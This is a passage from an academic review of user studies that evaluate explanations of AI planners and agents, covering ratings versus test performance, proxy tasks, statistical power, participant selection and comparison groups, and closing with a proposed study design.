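A study that collects both ratings and test scores can check whether they agree. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, did this with 231 people and a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. The car followed a policy simple enough to write down completely. Each participant saw it in one of four forms:

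- a decision tree, in which the reader answers a question at each branch until reaching an action
- a paragraph of text generated from the tree
- a simplified and better laid-out text
- a short computer program

All four forms contained the same rules, so any difference in results should come from the presentation. Participants watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options. They then received the explanation and answered the same four questions again.

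In the second round, people with the tree made about 1.26 more correct predictions out of four than people with the simplified text (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.0) and 1.14 more than people with the basic text (about 0.4 to 1.8). These intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. The published difference, 29.1, is on a mathematically transformed scale and can't be converted to points on the questionnaire. The form of the explanation had no significant effect on trust.

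The ratings and scores disagree less than it may seem. Each person saw only one form, so nobody chose text over a tree, and people did not find the text significantly easier to use. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the tree led the simplified text by 2.52 points, but the researchers report a shift of 2.16 points in favour of the text among people with little experience of computer science. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. If both figures come from the same statistical model, the tree's advantage was small for most people, and their higher ratings for text were less mistaken than the averages suggest.

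Participants could also consult the explanation while making their predictions. Looking up an answer is easy in a tree, because the reader follows one branch and ignores the rest, whereas a reader of the text has to find the relevant sentence. The scores therefore measure how accurately people could apply each form, and a test without the explanation might have had a different result.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

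Predicting what a car will do is a proxy task, since passengers and engineers rarely need to do it for its own sake. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from such tasks carry over when people use an AI system to make their own decisions. Their experiments used photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated an AI system that answered correctly about three quarters of the time.

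The system gave two kinds of explanation, and participants saw each kind for half of the plates. One showed four example plates that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could suggest that the system had misidentified the food, for example by showing plates of sweet potato fries next to a photograph of churros, or by listing avocado and bacon next to a plate of beets and apples.

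In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 different people decided for themselves whether the plate was high in fat. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

| Outcome | Example plates | Ingredient list |
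|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people who predicted the AI's answers trusted the example plates more than the ingredient lists and preferred them, but their performance did not differ between the two explanations. People who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they overcame the AI's mistakes significantly more often with the example plates (p = 0.01).

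A designer who relied on the ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that left people more exposed to errors. The proxy task would have led to the better choice, but only by luck, since the ratings reversed when people had real decisions to make.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the proxy task takes more effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can decide about a plate of food after glancing at the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making the food decisions, and eight preferred the example plates, as people had in the proxy task. Speaking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and mostly graduate students.

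The researchers repeated both main experiments and report the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the difference on wrong recommendations comes from few decisions per person. If the second experiment had as many errors as the first, each participant saw three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation and, on average, got 1.9 of them right with the example plates and 1.4 with the ingredient lists. Across all recommendations, the two explanations led to similar accuracy.

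Although the ratings did not identify the better of two explanations, they did match performance on whether having an explanation helped. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than did people who saw only its recommendations, and they also made slightly better decisions (74% right compared with 68%).

Applying these results to planning is an inference, because classifying a photograph involves no sequence of actions or conflicting goals, and a person can often check the answer by looking. The explanation based on effort should apply at least as strongly to plans, since a plan with hundreds of steps is far more tiring to check than a plate of food. But a mission planner who must approve an expensive plan may study an explanation as carefully as any participant in a proxy task. No planning experiment described here has compared the same explanations on both kinds of task.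 In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, participants decided whether to accept a robot's route, which is closer to a real decision than the prediction tests are, but they worked with priorities the researchers had given them.

### The argument against relying on ratings

The argument against using ratings as evidence of understanding has three premises:

1. The purpose of a plan explanation is to improve what people know about a plan or planner, or what they do with it.
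2. People can rate an explanation highly for reasons unrelated to such an improvement.
3. People often cannot tell that the improvement is missing.

It follows that high ratings alone do not show that an explanation works.

A critic could reject the first premise for some uses. A passenger who cannot influence an automated car may want only reassurance, in which case a comfort rating directly measures the intended result. But researchers cannot use this defence if they justify explanations as a way to produce understanding.

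The pension experiment supports the second premise most directly, because people were equally satisfied with the software whether or not they learned anything from its explanations. Similarly, people in Fouilhé and colleagues' study rated conversational explanations as more helpful, although they did not find significantly better plans with them. Ratings also depend on what else participants have seen. The 100 people who rated robot routes saw both short and long explanations of the same route, so a short one may have seemed incomplete only by comparison.

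*Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. In the Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's ratings of an explanation and how accurately they used it to identify goals. People seem to judge their own understanding more accurately after a test. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their own understanding lower after they had to use it. Researchers who want ratings of understanding could therefore collect them after a test, without revealing the scores.

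The studies show that satisfaction ratings do not always match performance, but they do not show that ratings are worthless. There are too few studies, and they vary too much, to show how often the two differ. Researchers are also more likely to publish a surprising mismatch than an expected match.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings may show early on that people will refuse to read an explanation, in which case it cannot help them. Tambwekar and Gombolay based their questionnaire on the Technology Acceptance Model, which measures whether people find a system useful and easy to use and whether they intend to use it. They chose it because its scores correlate strongly with whether people adopt a technology. That correlation is for technology in general, and none of the studies described here tracked whether people kept using a planner's explanations. Still, one participant called the program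 version of the car's policy "functionally useless", and someone who thinks that is unlikely to choose to consult it, however accurate it is.

Ratings and comments can also expose a confusing presentation without testing what participants know about the plan. Vázquez and colleagues asked participants to describe the explanation they had just read about the building site. Of the 19 people who received one that the language model was meant to make detailed, 12 called it a summary. The researchers concluded that their instructions to the model needed to be more precise.

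This makes ratings useful early in a design, when researchers may have a dozen versions and no time to write a test for each. A few volunteers can reject the unreadable ones in an afternoon. Tests become necessary when the remaining versions all seem clear, because readers may not notice the differences that matter.

Even at the early stage, a few questions with right answers can show more precisely what needs fixing. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface for asking about the behaviour of a driving agent. Participants commented that it was complex and had too many options. Their wrong answers on test questions showed that some of them confused an agent that was behind another car with one that had a car behind it.

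## Sample sizes, participants, comparison groups and test problems

Most papers on explainable agents report no test on people. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 papers, 17 of which had not tested their methods on users. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 55 user studies among 238 papers, or 23%. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated a method with users, according to a later paper by Suh and colleagues. These shares of papers with user tests are far higher than the 0.7% from Suh and colleagues' own keyword search. Because reviewers choose which papers to include, none of these figures is an exact rate for the field.

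Many existing tests are small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which 81 had fewer than 100 participants. In the papers Wells and Bednarz reviewed, sample sizes ranged from three experts to 191 crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 of which omitted the number of participants.

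*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people to read two explanations and answer the question "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, nine said yes without needing to reread it. The paper concludes that its explanations make sense on first reading most of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for nine out of 12 is about 47% to 91%, so the true share could be just under half.

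### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. With two groups of equal size and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people, where d is the effect size (Cohen's d). The formula depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. A difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, 80% of studies will pass the threshold. Because d is squared, a study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

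The table applies the formula to group sizes from experiments on plan explanations.

| People per group | Smallest d detectable with 80% power | Experiment with groups of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | Krarup and colleagues' 2021 test of highlighted differences between plans |
| 20 | 0.89 | The 2021 study of goal-conflict explanations, for each task |
| 50 | 0.56 | The 2022 study of goal-conflict explanations, for each task |
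| 85 | 0.43 | Kumar and colleagues' comparison of pictures and text |

A study with 20 people per group can therefore reliably detect only large effects, and even 50 per group is slightly too few for a medium one.

A small study can also exaggerate the effects it finds. With 20 people per group, a difference is significant only if the measured d is at least 0.64. If the true d is 0.4, the study has about a 23% chance of detecting the effect, and any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least 60%. Journals and conferences tend to prefer significant results, so the published effects of small studies are likely to be too large on average.

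Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating in advance how many participants they need, but few report doing so. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022 and found that 194 gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) found the same omission in most papers from recent conferences on human-robot interaction.

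Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers drew at least one broad conclusion, meaning one about people or users in general. They counted "users prefer" as broad and "users preferred" as limited, so part of this result may reflect writing habits. They found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples in the quantitative studies (p = 0.061), and inferred that many of the broad conclusions lacked support. This inference is weak, because the papers with broad conclusions tended to have larger samples, and the link became significant (p = 0.027) when they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed.

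### When a difference is not significant

Researchers sometimes treat a result that is not significant as evidence of no difference. In their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues predicted that people would be as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones. They found no significant difference and reported that the data supported the prediction. But only about 30 people per group answered the questionnaire, enough to detect a d of about 0.7 with 80% power, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. (For their later pension experiment, they used an equivalence test, which is the right method for such a claim.)

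A confidence interval shows which differences a study leaves open. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, the 66 people in the conversation group averaged 20.8 points and the 65 in the template group 20.5. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 4.35 points, so the standard error of the difference is

4.35 × √(1/66 + 1/65) ≈ 0.76

and the 95% interval is 0.3 ± 1.5, or about −1.2 to 1.8 points. Conversation could therefore have raised scores by almost two points, lowered them by more than one, or made no difference. The study shows neither a benefit nor equivalence.

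The interval is narrow enough to treat the two interfaces as equally good for finding plans if a planner's users would not care about a difference of less than two points out of 27, but it is too wide if one point matters. Fouilhé and colleagues did not specify the smallest difference that matters, and choosing it after seeing the data would make it easy to reach the preferred conclusion. Confirming a true difference of 0.3 points would take about 3,300 people per group, which would hardly be worth doing.

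### Planning tasks are also a sample

If 1,000 parents all plan the same afternoon and those given explanations find better plans, the result is good evidence that explanations help parents plan that afternoon, but weak evidence that they help with other afternoons. The timetable may happen to contain a conflict that parents struggle to spot until an explanation mentions it.

More participants cannot solve this problem. Suppose researchers use m planning tasks, with n people per group on each, and the true effect of explanations varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ. If they measure effects in units of d, the standard error of the estimated average effect is

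√(τ² ÷ m + 2 ÷ (m × n))

Adding people reduces only the second term. If τ is 0.3 and 1,200 people all work on one task, 600 in each group, the standard error is about 0.31. If the same 1,200 people are spread over 12 tasks, it falls to 0.10. With a true average effect of 0.4, the one-task experiment could easily produce any estimate between −0.2 and 1.0, while the 12-task experiment would usually give one between 0.2 and 0.6.

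Eifler and colleagues list the number of domains in nine other user studies of plan explanations. A domain is a family of planning tasks with the same kinds of action, such as parcel delivery. Six of the studies used one domain, two used two, and one used four. Eifler and colleagues' own 2022 study used three domains but only one task from each.

The researchers in that study would have reported a clear success if they had run only Parent's Afternoon, and no significant advantage if they had run only Rovers. With one task per domain, they cannot tell whether the Rovers result comes from the unfamiliar setting, the mixture of time and resource limits, or the 102 conflicts in that task. The effect may not even differ between the three tasks, since a result can be significant in one sample and not in another by chance.

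The tasks were also not chosen at random. Eifler and colleagues write that the ideal difficulty "lies on a knife edge" between too easy and too hard, and they adjusted each task after small trial runs. They also tried to avoid bottlenecks, meaning goals that appear in a large share of the conflicts. This was sensible, because people who find a task trivial or hopeless reveal little about explanations. But the results apply most directly to similar tasks. A real timetable may well have a bottleneck, such as one appointment that clashes with almost everything else. Explanations might help more there because they identify the appointment, or less because anyone can see the problem.

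Fouilhé and colleagues used a single family timetable and acknowledge this as a limitation. They chose it to match the earlier study, which makes the two studies easier to compare but adds little evidence about other kinds of tasks.

Some experiments used many more test problems. Sukkerd and colleagues used 48 combinations of prices and robot routes, and Zhou and colleagues used 24 maps. Both could use this many because judging a route or finding a treasure is quick, whereas participants spent up to half an hour on each goal-conflict task. Researchers can still include many long tasks by giving each participant only one or two.

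### Who takes part

The participants in these experiments are mostly students or crowd workers, occasionally planning researchers, and rarely people who would use the planner in their work. Peters and Carman found the same pattern in explainable AI research generally. Of the 220 studies they reviewed, 152 were aimed only at lay users and 14 only at experts in the field where the system would be used, such as doctors or lawyers. In 107 of the 152, they saw no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background, so some of the lay participants may have been programmers.

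"Expert" can mean someone who understands planners, such as a researcher who designs search algorithms, or someone who understands the work being planned, such as a warehouse manager. Each may know nothing about the other's field, so they are likely to need different explanations.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) surveyed motion planning experts for *How experts explain motion planner output*. Motion planning computes the exact movements that take a robot from one position to another without hitting anything. The researchers sent a questionnaire to specialists they knew, who passed it on to others, and stopped recruiting when new replies added few new ideas. Of the 31 respondents, 29 had at least a year's experience, with a median of four years. They included 11 doctoral students, ten postdoctoral researchers, five faculty members and one person from industry.

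The experts often wanted a deeper cause than the explanation gave. In one example, a robot had to go round a table to reach a shelf. The explanation was that the planner had run out of time and would have found the expected path with 30 seconds instead of ten. Three experts replied that the explanation should include why that path took longer to find, and one remarked that running time "is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem". When another explanation listed three constraints that the planner could not satisfy together, three experts wanted to know why they conflicted. Seven of the 29 asked for hints about what to change to get the result they wanted.

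Lay participants in the 2022 goal-conflict study had more basic questions, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came. A motion-planning expert would probably not need to ask this about a robot. The two groups saw different planners and different explanations, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence that an explanation designed for one audience may not suit the other. One expert similarly said that an explanation comparing the costs of two paths would be useful to a new user but trivial to an expert.

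Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, report ratings that seem to come from the same questionnaire. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each of four explanations, compared with a neutral 4 for how well the experts' usual planners explained failure. This comparison is biased towards the new explanations, because the experts had specific examples of them to look at but rated their usual planners from general memory. The researchers also recruited the experts through their own network, and nobody had to use an explanation to fix a planner.

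#### The case for lay participants

Eifler and colleagues agree that the ideal study would use real experts, but say they are "notoriously hard to come by" in basic research on explaining plans, partly because the technology is abstract and has no immediate application. Crowd workers are available in large numbers, and larger samples can detect smaller effects. If Brandão and colleagues had divided their 29 experts into two groups, they could have reliably detected only effects of about d = 1.04 or more.

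Lay participants are easiest to justify when the task is one that lay people really do. Eifler and colleagues introduced Parent's Afternoon because most people know something about fitting errands and activities into a day. Crowd workers are reasonable stand-ins for the users of a family planner, but less convincing ones for the people who schedule a Mars rover. Experiments with lay people cannot show whether these experts would gain less from explanations, because they already know most of the conflicts, or more, because they know enough to make better use of each answer.

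Fouilhé and colleagues suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and so gain more from conversation. They base this partly on the correlation between questions asked and points scored in their conversation group. But everyone in that group was a lay user, so the correlation gives no information about experts.

Nor are experts always out of reach. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* found 35 studies with domain experts among its 121, and Fouilhé and colleagues based their list of question types on interviews with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. A within-subject design also makes a small group go further. If each person works both with and without explanations, and their two scores have a correlation of r, the total number of people needed is about

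15.7 × (1 − r) ÷ d²

With r = 0.5, about 25 people can detect the d of 0.56 that would otherwise take 100 people in two groups.

### What to compare an explanation with

The same explanation can look useful or useless depending on what the other group receives.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and no explanation | Does offering the explanation help? | Which part of it helps, and whether a simpler display would do as well |
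| One explanation and another | Which of the two works better? | Whether either is better than nothing |
| Explanation and the same information in another form | Does this way of presenting the information help? | Whether the information itself helps |

In the family's case, researchers could compare parents who are told that the match rules out cooking with parents who see only the plan. They could also compare this goal-conflict explanation with a contrastive one that shows an alternative plan. Or they could give both groups the same facts, with one group reading a sentence and the other a list of the combinations that fit into the day.

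Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment comes close to comparing groups with equal information, because both interfaces drew on the same conflicts and corrections. But the groups may have seen different facts, because the language model suggested questions and selected what to include in its answers.

Comparing a new explanation with another is informative only if the other is a credible alternative. Suh and colleagues found papers that compared a new method with an explanation containing grammatical errors or logical flaws. A new explanation that does better than a flawed one may still be worse than the software people already use.

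Shymanski and colleagues argue that comparing an explanation with none is also too easy a test, because almost any explanation will do better than nothing. They recommend comparing it with an empty explanation. Their chess experiment, in which participants practised puzzles and then solved new ones without help, shows why researchers need both comparisons. An informative explanation might say that a move attacked the king and rook at once, while an empty one said only that the move was the most advantageous.

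They scored each new puzzle as

1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so higher scores went to people who solved it quickly and with few mistakes. Every puzzle needed two correct moves. The averages were 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after empty ones, which correspond to two correct moves in about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. The difference between informative and empty explanations was significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between informative explanations and none was not.

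A study that compared informative explanations only with empty ones would have reported a clear success, even though part of the difference may have arisen because empty explanations made people perform worse. The group that received no explanations made this problem visible. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that reading explanations was annoying because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. With 20 to 25 people per group left in the test, the experiment cannot settle whether informative explanations help. It also did not support the claim that any explanation is better than none, since people who received empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied than people who received none.

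### A feasible study

A study of goal-conflict explanations could avoid most of these faults at moderate cost. It would test whether people learn the planning task from the explanations and whether what they learn helps them reject bad plans.

A program would generate 12 planning tasks, four each from family timetables, parcel delivery and staff rosters. It would vary the number of goals and the size of the conflicts, and some tasks would have bottlenecks. Each participant would work on one task, chosen at random.

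Participants would first have to pass the same practice task and attention checks. The software would then randomly assign them to one of three groups, and the analysis would include everyone assigned. Towers and colleagues say they would consider adding attention checks if they repeated their Ms. Pacman study.

- One group would see only plans, or a message that no plan exists.
- Another would also receive goal-conflict explanations, for example that adding the match means giving up cooking.
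- The remaining group would receive the same information as a list of what is possible, for example that the match fits with shopping.

The last two groups would have equal information in a strict sense. Anyone who knows every minimal conflict between the current goals and the match can work out the largest sets of current goals that leave room for it, and vice versa.

After 20 minutes of planning, participants would lose access to the tool and answer 12 questions about whether a given combination of goals is achievable. They would then receive new priorities and accept or reject eight plans, four of which would give up more than necessary. Finally, they would rate their satisfaction and trust.

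**Sample size.** If one extra right answer out of 12 is the smallest improvement worth having, and scores have a standard deviation of 2.3, the effect size (d) is 1 ÷ 2.3, or 0.43, which requires 85 people per group. If the effect also varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, this rises to about 100 per group, or 300 across three groups. If each person could earn up to £7.50, as in the study by Eifler and colleagues, paying them would cost at most £2,250 before the recruitment site's fees.

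The researchers would state in advance that the main comparison is between goal-conflict explanations and no explanations. For the two groups with equal information, they would report a confidence interval, which with 100 people per group would extend about 0.7 of a question either side of the measured difference. If the two forms had almost equal scores, the study could therefore rule out a difference of one question in either direction, whereas the comparison of conversation with templates could not rule out a difference of one point.

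**Experts.** Thirty people who draw up rosters or delivery schedules for a living would do two of the tasks closest to their work, one with goal-conflict explanations and one without, in random order. If their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, a sample of this size could detect a medium-sized benefit (about d = 0.5) among people who already know the work. It would be too small to detect a modest difference between experts and lay people.
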